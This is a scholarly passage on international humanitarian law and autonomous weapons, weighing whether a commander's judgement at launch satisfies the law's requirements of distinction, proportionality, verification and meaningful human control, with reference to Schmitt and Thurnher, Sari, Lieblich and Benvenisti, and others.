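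A fixed threshold may suit one place and not another. Suppose that, at a given threshold, the recognition software flags 99 per cent of tanks and mistakenly flags 1 per cent of civilian vehicles. In open country with ten tanks and ten tractors, about 99 per cent of the vehicles it flags will be tanks. Near a town with ten tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, the same threshold will flag about ten of each, so about half of the flagged vehicles will be civilian. To judge whether the threshold is reasonable, someone has to know roughly how many civilian vehicles are in the area. In Schmitt and Thurnher's scheme, that person is the commander at launch.

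### Time since the last human input

When people operate a weapon, they can sometimes keep judging the surroundings until impact. With an autonomous weapon, that opportunity usually ends at launch or, if operators can adjust the weapon in flight, when they can no longer do so. Schmitt and Thurnher concede that the longer it has been since a human last programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes.

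They give the example of pattern-of-life analysis, the study of how people in an area usually move and behave. Suppose staff watch a valley for two weeks and see no civilians on its eastern track. The commander accepts a limit of one civilian per tank, expecting that the weapon will hardly ever have to apply it. Then shelling closes the main road, and a town's traffic moves to the eastern track. The weapon now finds civilians near one tank after another and applies the limit each time. The programming contains no mistake, but the commander accepted the limit because of an observation that is no longer true.

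Schmitt and Thurnher do not say how long is too long, and no single figure would work, because some places change much faster than others. They mention an American project for an unmanned vessel that could spend up to 90 days at sea hunting submarines, although at first it was to need an operator's approval before attacking. Fewer unexpected changes may occur in the deep ocean over 90 days than beside a road over three hours while a town is evacuating. They also suggest that a weapon unable to recognise civilians arguably needs a time limit as well as a geographical one, since few areas are always free of civilians.

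The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks the problem exists from the moment of activation. Its position paper (ICRC, 2026) states that a user who activates such a weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where. That is as true of the tank-hunting weapon one minute after launch as it is three hours later. Schmitt and Thurnher could accept this description, because in their account the commander judges the range of strikes the weapon might make in that area. The ICRC regards the same situation as a loss of human control and judgement, so the two sides disagree about whether judging the range is enough.

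Schmitt and Thurnher accept that some launches would clearly be unlawful. An operator who sends a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants into an area where the two mix has committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack. It would also be unlawful to leave a weapon's sensors off when they could distinguish military aircraft from civilian ones and both might be present. Schmitt adds that a person breaks the rule of proportionality by launching a weapon into a situation where its attacks are likely to cause excessive harm.

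### Whether the law accepts so early a judgement

Sari challenges the step about timing by dividing the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding that a kind of object is a lawful target, and establishing that the particular object is one. At noon the commander can complete only the third task, by deciding that enemy tanks are military objectives. The others have to wait, at least in part, until there is an object to verify.

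He argues that the proportionality rule also applies only once the weapon has chosen a target, because the expected harm and the military advantage both depend on what the actual target is, what it is doing and what surrounds it. If this is right, the commander who settles on one civilian per tank at noon has not yet made the determination that the law requires. Sari does not conclude that the weapons are unlawful. Planners could have a human make the assessment after the weapon has found its target, which would slow the attack. They could leave it to the machine, though he thinks current AI cannot do this, or program the weapon to break off whenever civilians are at risk.

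Schmitt and Thurnher's preset limit does not clearly fit any of these options, because people decide what a tank is worth and the machine only estimates and compares. A defender could say that the commander has made a conditional judgement that destroying a tank in this area this afternoon will not be disproportionate if there is no more than one civilian beside it. This is a real judgement, which can be right or wrong. But the more the possible cases differ, the harder it is for one judgement to be right about all of them.

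Sari gives two examples that illustrate the difference. The Harpy, the radar-hunting drone, compares the transmissions it detects with a library of known enemy signals and dives at the radar if it finds a match, aborting if the radar stops transmitting. The signal itself defines the category of target, so the match applies the human classification directly. The other example is based on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition that recognises targets from images. An operator normally assigns each munition a target, but Sari imagines a version that searches for several kinds of target, ranks the ones it finds and divides its attacks among them. It would rely on learned visual features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones. The judgement at launch would have to cover far more varied cases than for the Harpy. Even with the Harpy, though, a matching signal does not show whether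 anyone is standing next to the radar.

Some existing weapons already involve a long delay between judgement and impact. Schmitt and Thurnher mention an air-launched cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles, which can spend a long time in flight. Planners who send such a missile against a particular building can study that building and its neighbours before launch, whereas the commander at noon cannot do the same for a tank that nobody has found.

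### In which sense people leave the loop

Early in the same article, Schmitt and Thurnher predict that the United States will probably stop keeping a human in the loop for lethal targeting. They give three reasons. Remotely operated aircraft need many people, at least 55 for a single Predator drone by some estimates. Enemies are getting better at jamming and hacking the links to these aircraft. And future combat may be too fast for human operators to keep up with. Some forty pages later, they conclude that humans are never really "out of the loop".

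These statements are consistent because they refer to different loops. The prediction is about a person approving each engagement, which is what Human Rights Watch meant by a human in the loop, while the conclusion is about the whole sequence from programming to launch. A commander who launches the tank-hunting weapon at noon and does not approve its engagement at three is out of the loop in the first sense, but has still decided what the weapon may attack, where and within what limits. In the passage on subjectivity, Schmitt and Thurnher say more cautiously that the label "human out of the loop" is "somewhat misleading". This description is better because the label is accurate about the engagement at three and misleads only someone who takes it to mean that no human made any of the decisions behind it.

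However, the reasons for their prediction weaken one of their remedies, adjusting a limit in flight. Jamming makes autonomy attractive but also stops operators from making the adjustment, and in very fast combat they may not have time even if the link works. Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledge the jamming problem in a footnote, where they write that commanders who knowingly send a weapon underwater or into an area with heavy jamming should recognise that the launch will most likely be their last opportunity to exercise judgement.

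## Planning as control: what a commander chooses before launch

If the launch is the last chance to exercise judgement, it matters how many decisions people have made by then. Writers who start from military practice think that people have made most of the important decisions in the earlier phases of targeting. On this view, planning is itself human control over the attack, even if nobody is watching when the weapon strikes.

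### Where people exercise the control

Roorda argues that no rule of the law of armed conflict requires a weapon to be able to tell soldiers from civilians or weigh proportionality. The law governs the effects of an attack, and people can keep those effects lawful by using a limited weapon only where its limits do no harm. He therefore calls the debate about whether robots will ever pass the legal tests speculative and irrelevant. He also thinks that anyone who says the human is out of the loop must be defining the loop very narrowly.

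The last decision that can still influence the result is then very important. For a sniper, that decision is the trigger pull. For a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it comes some time after launch, and for the tank-hunting weapon it is the launch itself. The person making the decision has to consider the present situation and how it might change before impact, how the weapon is likely to behave, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and the orders require. If they are not convinced that the effects will be lawful, they must postpone or cancel the launch.

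More planning may remove the doubt. The commander can shrink the search area, shorten the mission, gather more intelligence, put a cordon round the area, or restrict the weapon to targets that look nothing like the civilian objects nearby. (Roorda notices a paradox here. A weapon sophisticated enough for complicated missions may also be harder to predict, so a commander may give it less freedom than a simple one.)

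Ekelhof agrees that people exercise control before launch, but she does not place that control in one decisive moment. She argues that staff do much of the work of selecting targets while they develop the target list, long before anyone fires. An intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told her that 85 to 90 per cent of targeting is intelligence work. The trigger pull is therefore a poor measure of human control, and she compares studying it alone to doing a jigsaw puzzle while staring at one corner "through a soda straw". She also cites the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation, whose review of American drone operations found that reducing civilian casualties depended on the whole process, including planning and training, not only on the aircraft.

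Her account also helps critics, because people who exercise control throughout the process can lose it at any stage. In 2018 analysts could examine only 10 to 15 per cent of the video that American drones brought back, and the Pentagon had set up Project Maven to sort it with software. Software that chooses which footage an analyst sees, or labels someone a combatant, influences the target list before a commander reads it. By 2026, Sari reports, armed forces were using AI tools at every stage from finding targets to striking them, although no system automated the whole sequence. So a defender who says that people made the judgement earlier has to check that it was not made by another program.

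Another difficulty in applying Ekelhof's work to the noon launch is that she writes mainly about deliberate targeting and leaves aside the problems autonomy raises for dynamic targets, such as the tank at three o'clock. Dynamic targets may also be the usual kind in a large war, since she reports that NATO members learned in the Balkans and Libya that they could easily use up their prepared targets within days or weeks.

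The Dutch government has officially adopted a similar view, called the "wider loop". Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* describes it as the view that commanders exercise meaningful human control at the planning stage. On this view, a commander who plans the mission and orders the launch counts as in the loop.

Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, argues that the important choices come even earlier, when the weapon is developed and bought. He considers a weapon whose artificial intelligence reproduces human reasoning, and he thinks commanders in the field would "merely unleash" it. He compares it to a recruit who goes into battle straight from basic training, though even that recruit would soon learn something from the officers and the habits of the unit. The commander has no such influence on the weapon and must take its judgement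 largely on faith. Corn therefore wants the people who develop and buy the weapon to define exactly what it is for, to have it reviewed by lawyers who understand the software, and to refuse to field it unless they are more confident that it will comply with the law than they would be with a trained soldier. He would also shift criminal responsibility towards the officials who approve the purchase.

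He justifies the higher standard partly by saying that experts can inspect and debug software, while soldiers' flaws may stay hidden until they commit a crime. This was optimistic about machine learning. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that deep-learning systems have repeatedly made strange and potentially catastrophic mistakes in tests, which a human operator would easily avoid.

Roorda requires the commander to be satisfied about how the weapon will behave, but Corn thinks the commander has little basis for judging anything beyond the paperwork. They disagree partly because they imagine different weapons. An officer can understand a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters well enough to know where to send it, but may be unable to predict one that reasons its way through a town. For the second kind of weapon, the check Roorda requires at launch would be worth very little without the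 testing Corn demands beforehand.

### A target, a type of target or a mission

A commander who decides in advance can leave very different amounts for the system to decide. The commander might choose one target, such as the tank a scout has just seen behind a particular barn, or a type of target within limits, such as enemy tanks in this valley until four o'clock. Or the commander might set only a mission, such as stopping the enemy's armour from reaching the river by nightfall, and leave the system to work out whether to attack tanks, fuel lorries or a bridge.

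When the commander chooses the tank behind the barn, the weapon only has to reach it. Sari says such a weapon selects nothing, even if it uses sensors to hit more accurately, and the June 2026 draft text in the United Nations talks excludes it from the category of autonomous weapons for the same reason. The claim that human judgement only moves to an earlier phase is most convincing here, because somebody looked at this particular tank and decided to destroy it.

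The claim fails when the order states only a mission, because nobody has decided that fuel lorries are lawful targets in this operation, or that the bridge is worth the harm its loss would do to the town on the far bank. Roorda himself makes an exception for machines that would take over the whole targeting process, an idea he found disturbing but unrealistic in 2015. Sari still considers it unrealistic for a deployed weapon. The most cited example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone that forces in Libya reportedly used against retreating troops in March 2020. A United Nations panel described it as having a true "fire, forget and find" capability. But finding a target in flight is a much smaller task than working out which kinds of target to attack, and Sari notes that the panel's account does not show that the drone did the latter.

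The noon launch falls between these cases, as do most of the weapons in dispute. The commander chooses a type of target, and the weapon needs a target profile, which describes that type in terms its sensors can detect. The profile is a shape and a heat pattern for the tank-hunting weapon, a library of radar signals for the Harpy, and a certain weight on a pressure plate for a simple landmine.

A profile never exactly matches the legal category it stands for. The law permits attacks on military objectives, but sensors detect only heat, shape, weight or radio waves, and people have to judge how closely these correspond to what the law permits. A tank whose crew is climbing out to surrender may have the same shape and heat as one that is about to fire. The match also depends on the place. A heavy tracked vehicle with a hot engine is probably a tank on a front line but may well be an excavator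 beside a quarry.

Article 36, the British organisation that brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, argues, much as the ICRC does, that a user who relies on a profile may not know which object the weapon will strike, or when or where. Richard Moyes, a co-founder, argued in 2016 that a human must therefore apply legal judgement to the attack on the specific target at the time, and that programming a machine to do it instead amounts to giving up human agency under the law.

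Roorda would answer that the user can reduce all three uncertainties. Restricting the weapon to one valley for one hour narrows where and when it can strike, and if scouts report that the valley contains only a tank company, the commander also knows roughly which targets it will strike. If the limits are tight enough, choosing a type of target is almost the same as choosing a target. This is a good answer, but it makes human control depend on how tight the limits are. A commander who sends the same weapon over a whole province for a week has also "decided in advance", but knows much less about what it will strike.

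### What counts as one attack

Among lawyers, this dispute is about how to count attacks. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", which does not settle where one attack ends and the next begins. If a weapon launched at noon destroys one tank at three and another at half past three, the definition leaves open whether the commander has made one attack or two.

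The claim that human judgement only moves to an earlier phase needs something like the reading that a whole deployment is one attack. The attack then begins at launch, and the judgement the law requires is the commander's judgement about the deployment. This reading sets no obvious limit on how long an attack can last. If a vessel hunted submarines for 90 days, that would be a single attack, and the advantage gained over the whole period could make almost any one strike look proportionate. The reading also helps the commander less than it first appears to, because the duty to call off an attack when a target turns out to be unlawful would last for the whole deployment, with nobody there to carry it out.

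If each engagement is instead an attack, the attack on the tank begins at about three o'clock, and no human judged it. The legal scholar Diego Mauri holds that a weapon system attacks when it releases force against a selected target. Jonathan Kwik, another legal scholar, traces much of the disagreement over these weapons to differing definitions of an attack, and observes that the narrowest definition would essentially rule autonomous weapons out. A 2021 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute left open whether the danger to a target begins when the weapon selects it, when the weapon identifies it as a possible target, or as early as activation, which would make switching the weapon on rather like laying a mine.

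The ICRC's 2026 position, as Sari reports it, combines the two readings. Every strike is a separate attack, but each begins when somebody activates the weapon. The user must therefore assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period. Each attack then receives a human judgement, but the judgement at activation becomes extremely demanding, so the ICRC wants rules that restrict the targets, area and duration. Roorda recommends similar precautions but trusts commanders to adopt them when they see the need.

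Sari's argument that the commander cannot finish verifying the target at noon applies under any of these readings. He bases it on the treaty's wording, "the objectives to be attacked", which he takes to mean particular people and things.

He also cites judgments of the Yugoslavia tribunal. In *Strugar*, on the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges would not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls, and looked for credible intelligence about the specific target. In *Dragomir Milošević*, the appeal judges refused to accept that the general character of a zone made attacks there lawful. Both cases were about people shelling cities, so neither shows how a court would rule on an autonomous weapon in open country. But they do suggest that the presence of tanks in a valley would be a weak defence for hitting something else there.

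Sari argues that if machines may never make legal assessments, no autonomous weapon can be lawful, because the particular target has to be verified after launch. Lieblich and Benvenisti accept that result, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari reads the treaty as placing the duty to verify on the people who plan or decide upon an attack, without saying what instruments they may use. On this reading, a machine may verify targets if it does so well enough, but people must take part where they could feasibly do it more reliably, unless the delay would lose too much of the military advantage.

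This is probably the best legal defence of the noon launch, but anyone who uses it must give up a large part of the earlier-phase claim. On Sari's account, the machine judges after launch whether this object is a tank. Even if that is lawful, a defender can no longer say that autonomy changes only *when* humans make the required judgements.

### Mines, missiles and other hard cases

Armed forces have long used weapons that act after their operators have finished with them. Comparing a few of these weapons shows what each side of the debate is committed to.

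| Weapon | What people settle beforehand | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Fire-and-forget missile | The particular target | The exact point of impact |
| Long-range cruise missile | The particular target, usually a place | Whether the facts change during a long flight |
| Ship's automatic missile defence | A type of threat, near this ship, while the system is on | Which object it will shoot at, and when |
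| Landmine | A place and a trigger, such as weight | Who or what will set it off, and when |
| Searching munition | A type of target, an area and a period | Which target it will strike, when and where |

Anyone who objects to the noon launch because of the delay would have to question long-range cruise missiles too, which hardly anyone wants to do. A missile with a range of 2,000 miles, flying at 500 miles an hour, can take four hours to arrive, an hour longer than the tank-hunting weapon took to find its tank. Delay does matter, and the British military manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a lawful target once the formation moves elsewhere. A missile already on its way would then hit the empty building. Even so, planners would have judged that particular building before launch, which nobody had done for the tank.

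A critic can therefore drop the complaint about delay and object only that no human judged the particular target. This objection applies to neither kind of missile, provided that the fire-and-forget missile has a particular target. Some missiles lock on only after launch, and Sari points out that if the operator lets the seeker accept anything of the right class within a search area, the missile becomes a searching munition.

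The revised objection has a drawback too, because it also applies to the ship's missile defence. The American Phalanx gun fires at incoming missiles that no person has selected, and it has been in service since 1980 with little protest. Corn explains why by comparing it with the anti-personnel landmine. Neither can tell a lawful target from an unlawful one, but the gun's setting protects civilians because a fast, low object heading for a warship at sea is almost certainly a missile. A mine's setting offers no such protection, since the person who steps on it may be a soldier or a child.

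The comparison also weakens Corn's claim that commanders will have little influence on whether a truly autonomous weapon obeys the law. He attributes the difference between Phalanx and the mine almost entirely to where people use them, and somebody in the field chooses the place. He could reply that place will matter less once a weapon can reason, but that is not yet known.

A target profile that is nearly perfect around a lone ship is much less reliable where friendly aircraft share the sky. Patriot is also a defensive system, but one of its batteries shot down an American Navy F-18 in such airspace during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

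So a critic who wants to keep Phalanx has to argue more narrowly that the lack of a human judgement about the particular target matters when things that match the profile may differ in legally relevant ways. I think this version of the objection is right, and it no longer rules out every autonomous weapon. It rules out using the tank-hunting weapon near a town or a quarry, but is a much weaker objection to using it in an empty desert.

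Landmines are a problem for the view that planning and launch are enough to put a human in the loop. A soldier buries a mine on purpose, at a spot an officer chose, knowing what will set it off. By that standard the mine has a human in the loop, although it may kill a farmer years later. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines. A defender of the wider loop can correctly answer that the mine fails Roorda's test, since nobody could be confident that it would harm only lawful targets. But then the mine is objectionable because the judgement behind it was bad. The earlier-phase claim is only that a human made a judgement earlier, and that alone did not protect the farmer.

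The American approach to mines fits this diagnosis. Corn notes that the United States stayed out of the treaty banning mines, used mines that destroy themselves after a fairly short time, and limited where troops could lay them. Both measures reduce how much the person laying a mine has to foresee.

Sari objects to comparing mines with weapons like the Harpy because a mine waits for something to disturb it and applies no real criteria, whereas the Harpy searches for targets that match its library. This difference is a good reason for lawyers to treat the two separately, and the United Nations talks do so because mines already have their own protocol. It matters less for the question of human judgement, because a machine's searching adds no human judgement. The Harpy is better than a mine mainly because the people who compiled its library defined their targets far more precisely than a mine's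 designers can with a pressure plate.

Planning still leaves a good deal open. The Harpy can reportedly fly more than 300 miles and then search for two and a half hours for radars whose positions nobody knew at launch. An American HARM missile fired at a radar the crew has already located has the same effect on the radar. The only difference is that somebody knew before launch which radar the HARM would be aimed at and could ask what stood next to it.

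### Varying control by weapon and setting

Amoroso and Tamburrini think the wider loop is much too permissive. They grant that it has some use when planners know in advance that a target exists and where it is. They find it largely unhelpful for targets that turn up later, and they are most worried about weapons that loiter near civilians. A state owes those civilians continuing care, but it loses the means to provide it if its soldiers can no longer influence what the weapon does.

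They want human control to do three jobs. It should stop a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, it should ensure that somebody can be held responsible, and it should keep decisions about people's lives with a moral agent. No single formula can secure this for every weapon, they argue, because a rule strict enough for a drone over a town would also forbid a ship to defend itself. They therefore distinguish five levels of control, adapting a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

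1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can abort.
5. Software selects and attacks in pursuit of the goals people gave it at planning or activation, and nobody intervenes further.

The first two levels would normally be required, but states could agree on exceptions depending on the mission, its location and how the weapon works. Level 3 would be enough for a target that people had already picked during planning, since the operator would only have to confirm that nothing relevant had changed. Level 4 would be enough for systems that protect ships, vehicles or inhabited sites from incoming fire. Level 5 would never be acceptable. Loitering, machine learning and swarming would be reasons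 for stricter control, because they make a weapon harder to predict.

This scheme handles most of the hard cases sensibly. It permits Phalanx and a cruise missile aimed at a building that people selected, and it does not treat a mine as under human control just because somebody chose where to bury it. But level 5 is the wider loop, so the scheme rules out the noon launch everywhere, even in the emptiest desert. A weapon searching for targets of opportunity there or on the high seas would need a human to confirm that no civilians were present and then to approve each attack. The scheme would also forbid the Harpy as it normally operates, although Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise stricter proposals for putting at risk weapons whose lawfulness nobody had disputed.

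Amoroso and Tamburrini make a strong case for human approval at the moment of attack when weapons loiter near civilians, where conditions can change faster than any plan. Their case is weaker in a desert where a commander has good evidence that a small area will contain only enemy tanks for the next hour, because approval then adds little protection for civilians. They reply that the approving human can check whether anyone in the target has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. That is a real benefit, but the operator can make this check only with a working radio link to the weapon's sensors, which the enemy may jam.

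## The objection that discretion is fixed in advance

If the enemy jams the radio link after a commander makes a decision at noon, only the weapon can check the tank at three o'clock. Lieblich and Benvenisti argue that using such a weapon is unlawful, however good the commander's judgement was. They wanted an objection that did not depend on forecasts of civilian deaths. Lieblich thinks people who object on principle have not supplied a satisfactory one, because they appeal to dignity and due process without explaining why these peacetime ideas apply in war. He and Benvenisti look for the explanation in administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers.

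### From public power to the tank at three o'clock

Older law treated war as a struggle between whole peoples. Under the Lieber Code, the Union army's rules in the American Civil War, the citizens of a hostile country were part of the enemy and had to expect the hardships of war. Nobody owed them due process. Lieblich argues that most wars now set a strong state against an armed group, often in a territory with no government that can answer for the inhabitants. The attacker decides what happens to those civilians and may be the only party able to protect them. He concludes that the attacker exercises executive power over individuals, much as a public authority does, and can do so even before it fully controls the territory.

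Officials who hold such power must exercise discretion, which means considering each decision in light of the purpose for which the law gave them the power and the rights and interests of the people it affects. Lawyers say that an official who fixes the answer beforehand, and so cannot respond to the particular case, has "fettered" that discretion. Lieblich admits that the law of armed conflict does not refer directly to administrative law, but he uses administrative law to interpret the duty of constant care in Article 57(1) as a duty to keep exercising discretion throughout the hostilities.

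He then argues that this duty lasts until the final moment before someone pulls the trigger. Commanders and their subordinates have to exercise discretion both when they plan an attack and while they carry it out, and he cites the treaty's rules on verifying targets and calling off attacks. With no human in the loop, the weapon would have to exercise discretion in that final moment.

Lieblich says an autonomous weapon cannot reconsider how it interprets a situation, because it lacks metacognition, the ability to think about one's own thinking. A soldier may realise that the usual way of reading a scene no longer makes sense and look again, whereas a weapon that runs on predetermined algorithms keeps applying them. A state that uses such a weapon therefore acts on what he calls bound discretion, because people have settled the weapon's response in advance and the particular case can no longer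 change it. He regards this as arbitrary in itself, even when the result is good.

### What the judgement at noon leaves out

Suppose a weapon may kill at most one civilian for each tank it destroys, and at three o'clock a farmer is sheltering behind the tank. The weapon counts one person and fires. Lieblich's two grounds for the duty, respect for the individual and the quality of decisions over time, give different reasons to object.

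Respect requires the state to consider the farmer's own case before it takes his life, and here nobody has done so. He is merely "factored", in Lieblich's word, into a process that people designed before anyone knew he was there. Even if a careful officer would have approved this particular strike, the quality of decisions also suffers, because a force that commits itself to fixed responses cannot adjust them as the war changes.

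Schmitt and Thurnher would say that people exercised judgement when they programmed the weapon and when they launched it. Lieblich replies that this restates the problem, because it concedes that nobody exercises discretion in real time. He thinks it makes no difference whether the programmer or the commander exercised it earlier, and he also doubts that the commander could foresee enough.

A blunter version of the objection is that the earlier-phase claim is reassuring but does not solve the problem. Lieblich himself only calls the claim "unconvincing". Someone who asks whether a human was involved in the farmer's death can truthfully be told that a human chose the valley, the limit and the time of launch. That answer is rather comforting, but it is still true that no one judged the farmer's particular case.

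The claim that human judgement only moves to an earlier phase can still be true if discretion is fixed in advance. If the law requires only a reasonable human decision about the whole deployment, then judgement exercised at that earlier phase can satisfy it. Lieblich and Benvenisti need their premises to show that the law requires more.

### How late the duty runs

A gunner who has fired a shell has no further say in what it hits either. Lieblich answers that the delay between firing and impact is negligible for bullets, shells and ballistic rockets, so circumstances are very unlikely to change in that time. This answer does not cover long-range cruise missiles. He accepts that landmines involve a long delay and suggests they may be indiscriminate for that reason. He also thinks a reasonable commander will use mines sparingly because they are obviously dumb, but may let a sophisticated weapon's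 apparent discretion replace their own.

The answer about delay addresses the quality of decisions, but it does little to address respect for the people killed. A gunner who shells a map reference knows nothing about the individuals there, even at the moment of firing. If respect requires someone to consider each person before killing them, much ordinary artillery fire fails to meet that requirement, however short the shell's flight. Lieblich could require only that someone think, at the last opportunity, about whoever might be there. But a commander who thinks hard at noon about the farmers in the valley has arguably done that.

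Periodic human control helps protect the quality of decisions by keeping the general judgement up to date. This deals with much of the worry about changing circumstances, but it does not ensure that anyone judges the particular case. The Geneva Academy, a centre for humanitarian and human rights law, asks in a briefing for "continuous or at least frequent, periodic" human control over every individual attack, along with limits on area and time that let people notice changes and adjust. If an officer reviewed the tank mission every fifteen minutes, a collapse of the enemy's front at two could lead to new orders by a quarter past. The officer would probably still not have seen the tank that the weapon found at three.

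### War between equals

The view of war as administration fits some wars much better than others. Lieblich and Benvenisti made an early version of the argument in *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014). They expected advanced armies to use the weapons in "virtually all instances" against unaccountable armed groups living among unprotected civilians. That prediction now looks wrong, because drones with autonomous functions are being used in Ukraine, in a war between two states with working governments. The noon launch seems to be part of a similar war, since the enemy has tank formations.

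A working government can warn its people, evacuate them and demand an explanation from the attacker, which narrows the gap in protection on which Lieblich bases the attacker's special responsibility. But none of that helps the farmer at three o'clock, because his government cannot stop the missile. The attacker has as much power over his life as it would have in a failed state.

Additional Protocol I is mainly about wars between states, so its duty of constant care applies in those wars whether or not war resembles administration. A critic who gives up the comparison with administration can still rely on the duty, but loses the main reason for reading it as an official's duty to consider each case. Constant care might then mean something weaker, such as continuing to gather information about civilians and changing plans in response. A force could do much of that without anyone judging each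 tank as a target.

Lieblich also argues that, whatever the kind of war, a state may not treat enemy civilians worse than a minimum standard, in ways it would never treat its own people. He asks whether states would let autonomous weapons make decisions that affect their own citizens, and cites a 1995 European directive that gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing.

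This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the directive did not apply to defence or state security and allowed exceptions with safeguards. The question is still a good one, but the answer may not support his argument, since a state fighting an invader on its own soil might well launch the tank-hunting weapon over its own farmers.

### Whether the duty protects enemy soldiers

Some defenders of autonomous weapons, including Schmitt and Thurnher as cited by Lieblich, say that a weapon should be banned only if every possible use of it would be unlawful. They point to deserts and the open sea, where there may be no civilians. If soldiers, such as the tank's crew, are lawful targets simply because they are soldiers, the commander at noon has already decided everything that matters.

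Lieblich accepts that lawyers have traditionally read the law this way, citing Blum's *The Dispensable Lives of Soldiers* (2010). But he thinks the usual moral reason for allowing soldiers to be targeted is that they pose a threat. Even if the presumption of threat is strong, somebody has to be able to notice when it fails. His example is soldiers who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight because they have surrendered or are too badly wounded). He also mentions scholars who argue that armies should, where possible, capture enemy soldiers instead of killing them, though he concedes that this may not yet be law. He concludes only that the duty to exercise discretion "might apply" to enemy troops.

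The argument from threat is legally weak. The law allows armies to attack sleeping soldiers, so it treats the presumption of threat as a rule fixed in advance. The protection of soldiers who are out of the fight is much better support because it already binds everyone. But it requires somebody to recognise surrender or injury, which is largely a factual matter. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* reported that machines can recognise a soldier who raises his hands. A weapon that did this reliably would leave humans much less discretion in an empty desert, although a crew trying to surrender from inside a tank might be hard for any sensor to recognise.

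Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, suggest that using autonomous weapons could conflict with the humanitarian ethos behind the law even if the weapons obeyed every rule. Such a conflict would be a reason to worry about the desert case as well, but this objection differs from that of Lieblich and Benvenisti, who claim that the weapons break the law.

### What an order leaves to the soldier

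Lieblich and Benvenisti compare the weapon with a soldier who keeps exercising discretion until pulling the trigger. Bassok (2020), in *The Soldier as an Autonomous Weapon* (*Cornell Law Review*), replies that they misunderstand what an order is. He relies on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who described orders as "exclusionary reasons". People given an order have a reason to do what is ordered and a reason not to act on their own weighing of the arguments. On this view, a private ordered to hold a bridge should not reconsider whether it is worth holding.

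Criminal law reflects this. In many legal systems, a soldier who carries out an unlawful order has a defence unless the order was manifestly unlawful. Bassok's earlier chapter *Missing in Action* (2016) distinguishes two ways of recognising such an order. Its illegality may be obvious to a person of ordinary understanding, or the order may be so repulsive that the soldier feels it must be wrong, which Israeli courts described as a black flag flying above the order. Neither way requires the soldier to weigh the case as an official would.

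Bassok's main example is the Israeli army's "Early Warning Procedure". From 2002 to 2005, soldiers asked Palestinian residents to approach a neighbour's house and tell a suspect inside to come out. The army used the procedure hundreds of times before Israel's Supreme Court ruled it illegal. Military lawyers and the Attorney General had approved it, so a soldier who reasoned only about its legality would have obeyed orders to use it. Bassok argues that if lawyers cleared every order, Lieblich and Benvenisti could no longer distinguish a soldier from an autonomous weapon. He thinks the two would still differ because of the soldier's emotions.

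Bassok is right that they exaggerate how much soldiers decide for themselves. But a soldier's defence against punishment does not show that the army has met its own obligations. A court might excuse a gunner for obeying and still find that the attack broke the law.

Orders also leave some considerations open. An order to destroy the tanks in a valley settles whether they are worth destroying, but the gunner can still take account of a school bus stopping beside one of them. *Meaningful human command* (2023), which defends a way for commanders to stay responsible for autonomous weapons, accepts that military units must obey orders but can interpret them and deviate from a plan when required. The treaty's rule on calling off attacks also covers people who did not plan them.

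A weapon can have exceptions too. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, ask whether a future machine should refuse an order that appears manifestly unlawful. But programmers have to write a weapon's exceptions beforehand, whereas a soldier can respond to something nobody listed. I think the objection survives Bassok's reply in this narrower form. Soldiers rarely reconsider the whole decision at three o'clock, and the weapon should not have to, but somebody should be able to respond then to a reason nobody foresaw at noon.

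### British Oxygen and policies that stay open

Administrative law demands little more than this. To support the rule against fettering discretion, Lieblich cites *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, a British House of Lords decision reported in 1971. The company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and it wanted government grants towards them. The ministry refused because its policy was to pay nothing for items that cost less than £25, and the judges allowed the refusal. They held that an authority that handles many similar applications may adopt a policy so precise that it is practically a rule, as long as it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

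On this standard, people may settle a great deal in advance. A limit of one civilian per tank, for example, could be an acceptable policy if somebody remained ready to depart from it. But the farmer behind the tank cannot write to anyone about his case, as British Oxygen could to the ministry, so somebody or something has to notice the unusual fact on his behalf.

Remote adjustment would partly satisfy the standard. If staff can change the weapon's settings by radio, they can revise the policy in response to news that reaches headquarters, such as the collapse of the front or a column of refugees on the eastern track, provided someone is watching for that news and has the authority to act on it. But headquarters will not learn of a white cloth hanging from the tank's hatch if only the weapon's camera has a view of it.

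The weapon could deal with the white cloth by calling back to a human. If it has to call before every strike, a human is in the loop. Lieblich similarly says that a system people can significantly adjust up to the last minute may not be autonomous at all. If the weapon calls only about unusual cases, it remains autonomous in most engagements, and a human can depart from the policy only in cases the weapon classifies as unusual.

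Both remedies need a working link and enough time, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous military system may have neither. The result then depends on what the weapon does if it contacts a human and gets no reply. If it holds fire, the state gives up an attack because it cannot consider the case, and I think this would satisfy the *British Oxygen* standard. If it fires, the policy is closed to exceptions in exactly the cases that need a second look.

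The standard may also be too low for war. A company that fails to get a grant can apply again or go to court, but nobody can reconsider the farmer's case after the strike. Still, Lieblich relies on this doctrine, and it does not support a general rule that discretion exercised beforehand does not count as discretion. In 2026, Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, reached the compatible conclusion that it is sometimes permissible to deploy weapons that select and engage targets without human input or oversight at the time.

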